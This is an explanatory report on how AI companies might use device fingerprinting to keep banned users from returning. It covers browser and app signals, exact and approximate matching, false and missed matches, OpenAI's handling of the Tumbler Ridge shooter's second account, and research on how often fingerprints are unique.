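# Device fingerprinting to keep banned users off AI services: accuracy, evasion and consent

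## What is a device fingerprint, and how would it enforce a ban?

Device fingerprinting is a way of recognising a computer or phone from its technical characteristics, such as its screen size, fonts and graphics hardware, without asking anyone to log in. Advertising companies use it to follow people around the web, and fraud teams use it to spot suspicious logins. A company that runs an AI service, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, might use it to enforce bans. When the company bans someone for misuse, it closes their account, but they may need little more than a new e-mail address to open another on the same laptop. Coming back like this is ban evasion, and a person who comes back and breaks the rules again is a repeat misuser. If the company could recognise the laptop, it would know to check the new account more closely.

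### What a browser gives away

A browser sends some of the signals automatically. Every request for a web page carries a user agent, a line of text naming the browser, its version and the operating system, along with the visitor's preferred languages and a few other headers. *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (Doty and Ritter, 2025) calls the use of such data passive fingerprinting, because the site runs no code on the visitor's machine. Active fingerprinting needs a script, which the page delivers and the browser runs. Most of the browser functions that such a script calls need no permission from the user, according to *Browser Fingerprinting*, a survey of the research by Laperdrix, Bielova and colleagues (2019).

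The script can read the time zone, which the browser takes from the operating system, and the screen's resolution and colour depth. It can also test which fonts the machine has. In canvas fingerprinting, the script has the browser draw some text and shapes, then reads back the pixels. The same instructions can produce slightly different images on two machines, because the operating system, browser version, graphics card, fonts and edge-smoothing all affect the result. WebGL, a related function for 3D graphics, can reveal the name of the graphics card. In the audio test, the browser generates and processes a tone internally, without recording anything through the microphone, and small differences in the output reflect the machine's hardware and software.

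Each of these signals is weak on its own. In an early canvas experiment that Laperdrix and colleagues describe, 300 samples produced only 50 distinct images, and 172 of the samples shared the same one. Researchers measure how much a signal narrows down the possible devices in bits of entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of devices that show value i. Each bit roughly halves the number of devices a visitor could be using. In a 2018 study of about two million fingerprints from a French website, the canvas image provided 8.5 bits, the user agent 7.2, and the time zone 0.16, presumably because nearly everyone was in France. Bits from different signals can't simply be added together, because if you know that a machine is a Mac, you already know a good deal about its fonts.

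Much of this describes the browser rather than the machine, so switching from Chrome to Firefox on the same laptop changes the fingerprint. One technique in the survey can still link two browsers on one computer by running 31 WebGL drawing tasks chosen to expose the graphics hardware. It takes several seconds, while an ordinary fingerprinting script takes less than one.

### What installed software can read

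An installed app, unlike a website, has no browser between it and the operating system, but phones now limit what it can read. Google's *Best practices for unique identifiers* explains that ordinary Android apps cannot read the phone's IMEI (the number that identifies a handset to the mobile network) or its serial number from Android 10 onwards, nor its MAC address (the built-in number of its network hardware) from Android 6. The identifiers they can still read are mostly software ones. The Android ID, for example, changes when the owner resets the phone to factory settings, and since Android 8 it has been different for each app, as SecuRing's *The twisted world of Android Instance Identifiers* notes.

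Apple forbids fingerprinting even if the user has agreed to tracking, according to its developer document *Describing use of required reason API*. In *Apple Rejection*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer quotes a notice in which Apple rejected an app for fingerprinting, citing a licence term against deriving data from a device to identify it uniquely. Another forum thread, *Is device fingerprinting allowed for fraud detection purposes?*, describes a case almost identical to ban evasion, in which someone uses the same device to open a series of fake accounts. A reply, apparently from another developer, suggests using Apple's own device-checking tools instead.

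Command-line tools, which a person runs by typing in a terminal window, face fewer limits on reading device identifiers. Many programmers use AI coding assistants in this form. Microsoft's *MachineInformationProviderBase.cs*, a fragment of published source code, shows a tool finding the first active network card and hashing its MAC address, which means converting it to a fixed-length code. Hashing hides the original address, but the same card always yields the same code. *Telemetry (contributor guide)*, from the AI company DataRobot, lists a device ID made from a hash of the operating system's machine ID, or else from a random value that the tool saves. Both companies collect these values as telemetry, meaning usage data, but a service could also use them to build a list of banned machines.

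### Stored identifiers, IP addresses and attestation

DataRobot's saved random value is strictly a stored identifier rather than a fingerprint. A service places a stored identifier on a device and reads it back later, as with a cookie. Anthropic's *User identity and local data* describes another example, in the version of the company's desktop app that reaches its Claude models through another provider's cloud. The app generates a random identifier at first launch and writes it to a file. Deleting the folder that contains the file also deletes the identifier.

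A fingerprint leaves nothing on the device to delete. Doty and Ritter object that a user typically cannot clear or reset one, but an enforcement team would want it for the same reason. Websites can also combine fingerprints with cookies. In *SoK*, a review of web tracking, Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 measurement that found 1,150 of the top 30,000 websites using fingerprints to restore cookies that visitors had deleted.

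An IP address identifies a network connection. A whole office may share one, and a person can change theirs by switching from home broadband to mobile data. Some writers, including Doty and Ritter, count IP addresses and cookies as part of fingerprinting in a broad sense, but for bans it is useful to treat IP addresses, cookies and device fingerprints separately because they fail for different reasons. Device attestation is a signed statement from the device's maker or operating system. It can confirm, for instance, that a request comes from a genuine Android phone and not from a program imitating one, but that phone may still belong to a banned user.

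### From signals to a decision

To enforce a ban this way, a service has to collect signals when people sign up, and probably again as they use the service, so that it already has their fingerprints on file if it bans them. When it bans an account, it adds the fingerprints of the devices that account used to a blocklist. It then compares the fingerprint from every later sign-up with those on the list.

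The simplest comparison is an exact match. The service joins all the values, hashes them, and looks for the same hash on the blocklist. This is fast even with millions of entries, but it breaks easily. Şamlıoğlu, Taşçı and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThresholdFP* that a change in a single attribute can produce a completely new hash, which carries almost no information about how small the change was.

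Approximate matching keeps the individual values and measures how far apart two fingerprints are. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) formally defines one version, which compares a stored fingerprint f with a new one g. For each attribute a, it computes a distance between f[a] and g[a] and counts the attribute as matching if the distance is within that attribute's threshold. If enough attributes match, it treats g as a later state of f. For text, the distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, and for numbers it is the plain difference. For sets, such as a font list, it is the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A∩B| / |A∪B|, so adding one font to a list of 200 gives a distance of about 0.005. Categories must be identical to match.

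This can work because most of a fingerprint stays the same over time. *Guess Who?* (2020), a study of a large real-world dataset, reports that at least 90% of attributes can be expected to be identical between two observations of the same browser, even nearly six months apart.

Counting matches is crude because it treats every attribute as equally informative. Şamlıoğlu and colleagues instead give lower weights to attributes that change more often in practice, and add up the weights of the attributes that differ. A new browser version then adds little to the score, while a change in an attribute that hardly ever changes adds a lot. The score also accumulates across successive fingerprints, so a long series of small changes eventually pushes it past a limit, and the website stops linking the new fingerprints to the old ones. The website chooses the limit, and a higher one lets it follow devices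 for longer but leads to more mistakes.

Most of this research is about logins rather than bans. At a login, the visitor claims to be a particular customer, and the service compares the device with that customer's record. Someone signing up makes no such claim, so the service must search the entire blocklist, and each entry adds another chance of an accidental match. If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, a blocklist of 100,000 devices would flag an innocent newcomer almost 10% of the time. A banned user also only has to make their device look like a different one, perhaps by spoofing (deliberately reporting false characteristics), whereas someone breaking into an account must imitate a specific device.

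After the comparison, the service can let the sign-up through, send it to a human reviewer, refuse it, or demand a step-up check, an extra proof such as an identity document. Companies already sell tools that do the matching. One vendor, Fingerprint, describes in *Strategies to detect ban evasion in 2025* (2025) a product that combines more than 100 signals into a "visitor ID", which a customer can check against the IDs of banned users when someone opens an account. The vendor suggests a review or additional verification if the IDs match.

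### One laptop and a browser update

In a hypothetical case, a service bans the owner of a Windows laptop in New York that runs Chrome 150. Chrome then updates to version 151, and the owner signs up again under another name. Meanwhile, a stranger in Chicago with the same laptop model and default settings opens a first account.

| Signal | Laptop at the ban | Same laptop, updated | Stranger's laptop |
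|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Chrome 150 | Chrome 151 | Chrome 151 |
| Operating system | Windows | Windows | Windows |
| Screen | 1920 × 1080 | 1920 × 1080 | 1920 × 1080 |
| Time zone | New York | New York | Chicago |
| Fonts | factory set | factory set | factory set |
| Canvas image | image A | image A | image A |
| Exact hash | on the blocklist | no match | no match |
| Approximate rules | on the blocklist | match | match |

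The update changes one character in a user agent of about 110. The exact method hashes the user agent along with everything else, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the banned owner gets back in. This would happen soon, since the median browser in the volunteer data collected for *FP-Stalker* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) kept the same user agent for about 40 days. A service could leave the user agent out of the hash, as FingerprintJS, a widely known open-source fingerprinting script, does by default, but it would lose one of the more informative signals.

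The table's approximate method follows the simpler of the two linking procedures in *FP-Stalker*. The operating system and browser family must be the same, and the browser version may rise but not fall. The canvas image must be identical, and the user agent must be more than 75% similar. Time zone and screen resolution may differ, but no more than two attributes may change overall. The updated laptop passes with one change, and the stranger's laptop also passes, with two.

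Vastel and colleagues included a safeguard that would often prevent a stranger from being mistaken for a banned user. If a new fingerprint resembles too many known browsers, their procedure treats it as new. This only helps if the service stores fingerprints of its ordinary customers' devices as well as those of banned users. A service that has only a blocklist would find a single match and couldn't tell that ten thousand other laptops look the same. Protecting innocent people from wrong matches therefore gives the service a reason to fingerprint all its customers.

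### False matches and missed matches

The stranger in Chicago is the victim of a false match, in which a service wrongly links a new account to a banned person. One of two causes of false matches is a collision, in which two devices show the same fingerprint. Under approximate matching, a near-collision is enough. Had the stranger lived in New York and still been running Chrome 150, the two laptops would have had the same fingerprint, and exact matching would have made the error too. How often real devices collide depends heavily on whose devices are counted.

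A ban can also block the wrong person without any technical mistake. A brother and sister might share a computer, a library might lend one to the public, or someone might sell an old laptop. The service recognises the device correctly but misidentifies the person using it. More signals and better scoring reduce collisions, but if the brother is banned, even a perfect fingerprint would block his sister too.

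A missed match is the opposite failure, in which the banned user returns and the service does not recognise the device. The browser update caused a missed match under exact matching, and a new phone would cause one under any method. Loosening the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones, and it cannot help the service recognise a device it has never seen.

### When there is no device to see

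An AI company can fingerprint a user's device this way only if the device connects directly to its service, and often it does not. Businesses reach AI models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. If a homework app has 50,000 students, their phones connect to the app's server, and the server connects to the AI company. The company sees an API key, the server's IP address and whatever headers the app's software sends. It can't run a canvas test because no browser connects to it. A fingerprint of the server would be the same for all 50,000 students, so it couldn't identify one who misused the model.

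Resellers create the same gap, sometimes on purpose. The reseller's machine sits between the buyer and the service, so a banned person can buy access without their own device ever connecting to the service.

An AI company may be unable to identify the end user even in its own products. When customers run Claude Desktop through another provider's cloud, there is no Anthropic account or sign-in step, and Anthropic says it cannot trace the app's random identifier back to a real device or person. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, describes sessions that run in the cloud instead of on users' devices. In shared Slack channels, Claude works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields in their usage data to identify who made a request. In arrangements like these, the customer is better placed than the AI company to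 find out who typed a prompt, so banning that person depends on the customer's help.

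## What do AI companies do now when a banned user returns?

Most of the public evidence about how an AI company handles a returning banned user comes from one case. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name.

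### The second account

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the first account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today under its newer criteria.

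She also disclosed that OpenAI "has a system in place that seeks to identify repeat policy violators", including people who try to open a new account after a ban for violent content. The system missed Van Rootselaar. O'Leary did not explain why, or how the system recognises people.

WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) paraphrases O'Leary as saying that the shooter "somehow evaded" the company's systems. "Evaded" suggests some effort, such as spoofing or buying another phone, but O'Leary's letter contains no evidence of either.

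OpenAI has said little about when Van Rootselaar used the second account, but one of its court filings suggests she was using it months before the shooting. Some plaintiffs argue that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI disputed this and cited a message in which she complained about the newer updates. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so she presumably sent the message from the second. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused her prompts more than 1,800 times. If some of those prompts came from the second account, ChatGPT was refusing her requests while no one at OpenAI realised she was a banned user.

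Several failures would fit these facts. Van Rootselaar may have switched to a new device, or a browser update may have prevented an exact match. OpenAI may have been comparing only e-mail addresses or payment cards, and no device data. Its system may have detected a resemblance too weak to trigger a review. We therefore can't tell from this case whether device fingerprinting failed or whether it would have helped.

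OpenAI may also have found the second account through the shooter's name. In *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, Harrison Dupré infers from O'Leary's letter that this account carried her real name. The letter doesn't quite establish this, because O'Leary writes only that OpenAI found the account after the name became public. If both accounts did carry her name, OpenAI could have linked them without any device data, although a search by name alone would also return accounts belonging to other people with the same name.

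### Did OpenAI tell banned users how to come back?

Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that seven families sued OpenAI in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026, and that people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. The suits are mainly about OpenAI's failure to warn the police, but they also allege that its bans had very little effect because its own support text explained how to open another account.

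According to the text Harrison Dupré quotes, users could reuse the same e-mail address 30 days after a deletion, or "register immediately using an alternative email address". Someone with only one address could use a sub-address, which adds a tag to it. Mail sent to jane+new@example.com usually arrives in the inbox of jane@example.com. The text said that "our system will recognize the sub-address as a new account". The families conclude that "there were no safeguards to evade".

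Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* reports that the suit on behalf of one survivor, Maya Gebala, attributes this advice to a help article called "Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?". A June 2026 version of that article lists the reasons for deactivation and explains how to appeal, but gives no advice on opening a new account. OpenAI may have removed the advice by then, or it may have come from a different support message.

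An older complaint suggests that such messages did reach people whose accounts OpenAI had closed. In *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum from June 2025 or earlier, a customer writes that the support bot kept replying with the same message, which suggested signing up with a different email address or a sub-address. The message began by saying that it was for people who had deleted their own accounts.

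OpenAI's help pages could easily cause the same confusion. Banned users and people who deleted their own accounts see the same sign-in error, "You do not have an account because it has been deleted or deactivated". In June 2026, OpenAI's *Can you reactivate my deleted account?* explained this error as the result of the user's own deletion, and offered the sub-address trick to anyone who didn't want to wait 30 days. A banned user who looked up the error could easily have thought the advice applied to them. But another OpenAI page from that month, *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, allowed people to reuse an address only if the earlier account had been "fully deleted (not deactivated)".

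By September OpenAI had rewritten the first of these pages, *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*. It now asks readers to check whether they deleted their account or had it deactivated. It still gives the sub-address tip to people who deleted their accounts, and refers everyone else to the article on deactivation.

All this supports the families' claim that a banned person needed no technical skill to open a new account. It is weaker evidence for their claim that OpenAI had no safeguards, because a service can accept a sub-address at sign-up and still compare the new account with banned ones later. The service could easily link the two addresses in the example by ignoring the plus sign and everything between it and the @. The support pages also don't show that Van Rootselaar read the advice or used a sub-address.

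OpenAI has not directly answered this allegation in its statements to the press. In April, a spokesperson told Mother Jones that the company had "a zero-tolerance policy" on the use of its tools to assist violence, but declined to comment on specific allegations. OpenAI also declined to answer the magazine's earlier questions about the second account. In September, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied in a longer reply to Bond that public relations had influenced the decision not to call the police. OpenAI still maintains that it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

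OpenAI has focused on getting the cases dismissed. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, counted dozens of motions by mid-September. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in Canada, where most of the witnesses are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026), and that it does not have a duty to warn like a psychotherapist's. If OpenAI wins on any of these grounds, the court may never examine how the company's system for catching repeat violators worked. If it loses, the families' lawyers can demand internal records about that system.

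A separate case shows how much harder it is to ban a person than to close an account. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California court to order OpenAI to block a man from ChatGPT. Her request, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), also asked the court to make OpenAI "ensure the User has not created new accounts". She alleged that the man had used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her, and that OpenAI's safety system had flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". A judge decided that the account should stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI can block a known account by changing one record. To ensure that the man has no others, it would have to recognise him under a different name and address, and its assurance would be only as reliable as its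 matching.

### What OpenAI promised Canada

In her February letter, O'Leary committed OpenAI to strengthening its detection of people who return after a ban and to "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders". She also promised regular reviews of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. Those thresholds apply to what people write. Changing them might help OpenAI flag a returning user's new account for what they write there, but it would not help OpenAI recognise that it had already banned that person.

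A company that gives priority to the most dangerous users could match their devices less strictly. It might have a person review any account whose device loosely resembles that of someone banned for planning violence, but ignore anything short of a near-perfect match for a banned spammer. It would accept more false matches to miss fewer dangerous people. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI planned to do this.

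David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the promises "cold comfort" for the town, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. He wanted a national rule on when AI companies must report users to the police. Such a rule would partly compensate for weak bans, because a police report in June 2025 would have been useful whether or not OpenAI recognised Van Rootselaar when she returned.

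On 10 April, Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, adds that OpenAI had promised its own report on the new systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and policy violators. The institute should be able to learn from the protocols whether OpenAI compares devices. To learn how often the comparison succeeds, it would also need records of which accounts the system linked and what reviewers later concluded about them.

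Later that month, OpenAI's spokesperson told Mother Jones that the company had "already strengthened our safeguards". The statement is too general to show whether OpenAI had become better at recognising banned users.

### Limits on paid accounts per device

Around the start of November 2026, reports appeared that OpenAI had begun to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts people could use on one device or pay for with one card. According to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, anyone who reaches the limit is locked out, and signing out of one account does not make room for another. The consultancy says the limit is aimed at people who hold several subscriptions at about $20 a month to avoid paying for a more expensive plan.

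ctsd states as fact that OpenAI enforces the limit through device fingerprinting, and adds that using a VPN (which hides a person's IP address) or switching browsers won't easily get around it. Later in the same article, however, it complains that OpenAI has published neither the number of accounts allowed nor the technical mechanism. It describes no test of its own, and attributes the news to "current reports". Its claim about fingerprinting is therefore best read as a guess.

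OpenAI's help pages offer little evidence that the company limits accounts per device or card. On 1 December, *Account, login and billing*, an index of its help articles, listed one on using multiple ChatGPT accounts and another on how many accounts can share a phone number. It listed none on a device or card limit, though one of the articles could mention such a limit.

OpenAI could enforce a device limit without any fingerprinting. The ChatGPT app could store an identifier on the phone, and OpenAI could count the paid accounts that sign in with it. Signing out would not lower the count, which matches what ctsd describes. On a website, a cookie could do the same until the user cleared it. If the limit does still apply after a user switches browsers on the same computer, that would suggest OpenAI uses more than a cookie, such as the cross-browser graphics tests or perhaps just the payment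 card.

Even if OpenAI does use fingerprints here, a limit on subscriptions is different from a blocklist. Suppose the limit were three paid accounts per device. An advertising agency running five paid accounts on a shared computer would hit it without doing anything wrong. A banned user who came back with one new subscription would stay under it, and one who came back on the free version wouldn't count towards it at all.

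Enforcing a ban also requires OpenAI to remember a device for longer than enforcing the limit does. For the limit, it needs to know which paid accounts are active on a device now, but for a ban it has to keep the device's details after it closes the account, perhaps for years.

Still, much of the technology would be the same. A company that records which accounts have used which devices can easily check whether any account on a device has been banned. If the reports are right, OpenAI can probably recognise a device across several accounts, but nothing in the reports indicates that it uses this ability to enforce bans.

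### Phone numbers, app checks and outside suppliers

OpenAI openly links accounts by phone number. One number can verify the first API key for up to three accounts, and deleting an account does not reset the count. OpenAI therefore keeps some record of the number after the account is deleted, and enforcing a ban by device would require a similar record of the device. But the limit applies to API keys, and OpenAI does not present it as a way to catch banned users. A banned user who had used only one of the three verifications would apparently have two left, unless OpenAI also checks the number against banned accounts.

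The help pages contain hints of other checks. In its index of articles, OpenAI mentions blocks by Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, and tells users to look at their VPN, their location and "temporary IP restrictions". Those are checks on the connection rather than the device. In an earlier version of the index, from July 2026, OpenAI listed an app error called "DeviceCheckError". Apple has a tool for checking devices called DeviceCheck, so the ChatGPT app may well use it. In the entry, OpenAI advises people to check their clock and internet connection and restart the app, and doesn't mention bans.

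A few users believe that OpenAI has linked their accounts. In *Account deactivated after 6 hours*, a forum thread from August 2026, one of them writes that OpenAI immediately closed another account "created using the same domain", apparently meaning the same e-mail domain. The user had received no explanation. OpenAI may have matched the domain, the device, the payment card or the IP address, or it may have closed the two accounts for unrelated reasons.

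Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists Sift as a supplier of "fraud and abuse detection" for every product except Claude for Government. The entry is in Anthropic's list of sub-processors, the outside firms that process personal data on its behalf, as updated on 6 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the entry in *Sift fraud abuse detection US* (2026).

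Sift may be comparing devices for Anthropic, since fraud-detection firms often do this, as the vendor Fingerprint does with its visitor IDs. The entry does not list the data Sift receives. Fraud could also mean stolen payment cards or fake sign-ups, which a company would want to catch even if it never banned anyone for dangerous prompts. The entry covers nearly all products, so it presumably includes the API, where Anthropic generally can't see the end user's device. For API customers, Sift would have to work mainly from account, payment and connection data.

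ConductAtlas counts terms that allow a company to share data for fraud prevention on 288 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Some go further than the Anthropic entry. The dating app Tinder, for example, reserves the right to share data with its sister companies for safety and to ban people from those companies' services too. Users who read that clause at least learn that a ban may extend to other services, whereas they can't learn from an entry on a supplier list what happens after a ban.

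### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI has acknowledged that it tries to detect returning banned users, but it has not published which signals it uses or whether they include device fingerprints. It has not said how closely two accounts must match before it acts, how often it links the wrong people, or how many returning users it catches. The entry on Anthropic's supplier list gives none of these details either.

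A company could accurately report catching 10,000 returning users without knowing whether it had missed 500 others or 50,000. OpenAI learned about Van Rootselaar's second account because the police released her name, which will almost never happen with an ordinary banned user. A company could roughly estimate how many returning users it misses by banning test accounts and asking staff to return in the ways that real users do, with a new e-mail address, an updated browser or a different phone. To estimate its false matches, it could have reviewers investigate a random sample of the accounts that its system had linked to banned ones.

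## How often do different devices share a fingerprint?

Researchers have usually measured this with a uniqueness rate, the share of fingerprints in a dataset that belong to only one browser. In the large studies, the rate ranges from about a third to nine-tenths. It depends so heavily on how many browsers the researchers collected, and whose, that an AI company can learn little from it about its own users. To estimate how often its blocklist would block people it never banned, the company needs the probability that two randomly chosen devices share a fingerprint.

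### Entropy and the chance of a collision

Many studies also report entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is now the share of devices that show a particular complete fingerprint. If all fingerprints were equally common, 20 bits of entropy would mean 2²⁰, or about a million, different fingerprints, and two random devices would match about once in a million pairs. In practice some fingerprints are far more common than others, which makes collisions more frequent.

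If a random device shows a particular fingerprint with probability p, the chance that two random devices both show it is p². Adding this up over all fingerprints gives the collision probability, q = Σ p², which is the exact chance that two random devices share a fingerprint.

The probability q that two randomly chosen devices share a fingerprint is at least 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the entropy of the fingerprints in bits. If p is the fraction of devices that have a given device's fingerprint, then across all devices the average of p is q and the average of log₂ p is −H. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence −H ≤ log₂ q, or q ≥ 2⁻ᴴ. The two are equal only if all fingerprints are equally common; otherwise, using 2⁻ᴴ as the collision rate underestimates it.

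The collision rate estimated from entropy can be far below the actual rate. Suppose a service has a million devices, of which 100,000 are the same popular phone with the same fingerprint and the other 900,000 all have different fingerprints. The entropy is 18.3 bits, which corresponds to one collision in about 316,000 pairs. But about one in 100 random pairs consists of two of the popular phones, so q is about 0.01. The uniqueness rate is 90%, but each popular phone shares its fingerprint with 99,999 others.

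The gap was smaller in a real dataset. Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024), in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, collected 13 browser attributes from each of 8,400 people in the United States. The combined fingerprints had 12.1 bits of entropy, which suggests one collision in 4,400 pairs. The average participant's anonymity set, the group of devices that share one fingerprint, had 4.6 members. That participant therefore matched 3.6 of the other 8,399 people, or about 1 in 2,300.

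Nearly twice as many pairs shared a fingerprint as the entropy implies, and the true gap is probably wider. The measured entropy of a sample of 8,400 can't exceed log₂ 8,400, or about 13 bits, however varied the wider population is. This bias in small datasets is one reason *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, uses other measures.

### The large studies

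Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, ran the first large study in 2010. His website, Panopticlick, showed visitors how identifiable their browsers were, and most of them heard about it through social media or technology sites such as Slashdot. Of the fingerprints he collected, 83.6% were unique. The figure was 94.2% for browsers with Flash or Java, plug-ins that revealed extra details but which browsers have since dropped. A successor site, AmIUnique, collected more attributes and also relied on volunteers.

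Fingerprints were unique much less often when researchers sampled ordinary website visitors instead of volunteers who had come to test their browsers. For *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), Gómez-Boix and colleagues put a script on the weather and political news pages of a popular French website. They collected the same 17 attributes as AmIUnique, but Laperdrix and colleagues report that only 33.6% of the fingerprints were unique, compared with 89.4% for AmIUnique.

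Nampoina Andriamilanto and colleagues analysed 216 attributes from the same French experiment, first in *Guess Who?* and then at greater length in *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*. They found that 81.8% of fingerprints were unique.

| Study | Years of collection | Fingerprints | Attributes | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick | 2010 | 470,161 | 8 | 83.6% |
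| AmIUnique | 2014–15 | 118,934 | 17 | 89.4% |
| Hiding in the Crowd | 2016–17 | 2,067,942 | 17 | 33.6% |
| Andriamilanto and colleagues | 2016–17 | 4,145,408 | 216 | 81.8% |
| Li and Cao | 2017–18 | 7,246,618 | 35 | about 35% |
| Berke and colleagues | 2023 | 8,400 | 13 | 60.2% |

A browser with an unusual font can produce a new unique fingerprint every time it updates, so counting all of them inflates the uniqueness rate. Andriamilanto and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only the latest fingerprint from each of their two million browsers. The overall rate barely changed, to 81.3%, but it was about 84% for desktop computers and 42% for phones. More than 94% of the fingerprints each belonged to eight browsers or fewer.

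Those small groups add very little to the chance of a collision. If one popular phone made up 1% of the devices, it would add 0.0001 to q, over 200 times as much as all the unique browsers in this dataset combined. The few largest groups therefore contribute the most to q, and a uniqueness rate does not show how large they are.

Li and Cao's figure is the least certain in the table. Andriamilanto and colleagues deduced it from the published paper, and they suspect that Li and Cao counted repeat visits by one browser as several browsers with the same fingerprint. If so, the real share of unique fingerprints was higher.

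All but one of these datasets are now more than eight years old. Chrome and related browsers have since replaced the list of installed plug-ins, which was the most revealing signal in 2010, with a fixed list. Browsers have also removed detail from the user agent, and websites can now collect new signals. The old percentages are useful mainly for understanding why different devices share a fingerprint.

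### Why the results disagree

How often devices share a fingerprint depends partly on how many attributes are compared, since two laptops that match on 17 attributes may still differ on an eighteenth. *Hiding in the Crowd* and the Andriamilanto study covered the same visitors to the same website over the same six months, but the second used 216 attributes instead of 17, and its uniqueness rate was more than twice as high.

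How often fingerprints match also depends on whom a study recruits. AmIUnique and *Hiding in the Crowd* used the same attributes but sampled very different people. About 15% of AmIUnique's browsers ran on Linux, compared with less than 1% of those on the French site. People who seek out a website about online tracking probably customise their computers more than people checking the weather.

Geography had a similar effect. The time zone revealed almost nothing on the French site but provided 3.3 bits of entropy in AmIUnique's data. An AI service with customers around the world would therefore get more from time zones than a French news site does. Andriamilanto and colleagues argue that an international audience may be at least as distinctive as theirs, because foreign visitors would differ in time zone and language even if their machines were otherwise identical.

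Volunteer studies may also have recruited too many men. In Berke and colleagues' data, fingerprints from an all-male sample of 4,000 had 11.5 bits of entropy, compared with 11.1 for an all-female sample of the same size. In an earlier German study that did record gender, 76.5% of the participants were male.

Finally, the share of fingerprints that are unique falls as a dataset grows, because each new browser may match one already in it. When Berke and colleagues drew random samples of 1,800 people from their data, with equal numbers of men and women, about 78% of the fingerprints were unique. In the full dataset of 8,400 people, 60% were unique based on the same attributes.

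Impressive results from small studies may not hold for larger populations. In 2009 Jonathan Mayer could single out 96% of 1,328 browsers, and a later technique using 31 WebGL drawing tasks identified more than 99% of 1,903 devices. Either method might also work well on millions of devices, but these samples are too small to show that. In their review, Vekaria and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether findings about uniqueness apply to other devices, other populations or real browsing.

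### Newer measurements

*Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, covered a far larger population, examining the signals that more than 100,000 websites read from millions of Chrome browsers. To protect privacy, the researchers limited how much they collected from any one browser, so they had no complete fingerprints and could not count unique ones. Instead, they estimated the entropy of all the signals that a website had read.

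Their main improvement was to allow for overlap between signals, such as language settings and keyboard layouts. The researchers measured the overlap between pairs of signals as mutual information, I, the number of bits that one signal gives away about the other. They then calculated

H(all signals) ≤ Σ H(each signal) − Σ I(linked pairs),

where the links between pairs form a tree, so that no overlap counts twice. If language provided three bits, keyboard layout two, and they overlapped by one and a half, the pair would provide three and a half bits instead of five.

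Nearly all of the 10,000 most popular websites collected either far less than 20 bits of identifying information or far more. Bacis and colleagues explain that in a population of one billion, if all combinations of values were equally common, 10 bits would leave each person sharing a fingerprint with about a million others, 20 bits would leave them sharing it with about a thousand, and 30 bits would identify everyone.

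Those examples are best cases. Some combinations are much more common than others, so at 20 bits the average person would share theirs with more than a thousand people. The researchers' formula gives an upper limit on entropy, so there are even more collisions if the true value is lower. Their sample was also biased, since it included only Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data and the addresses of pages they visited.

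*What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) tested a newer signal, WebGPU, which lets a web page run general computations on the graphics card. Santos-Grueiro had volunteers' browsers run a set of these computations and recorded the results. All 1,095 records were different, and the WebGPU features added about 7.1 bits of information to what the browser and operating system already revealed.

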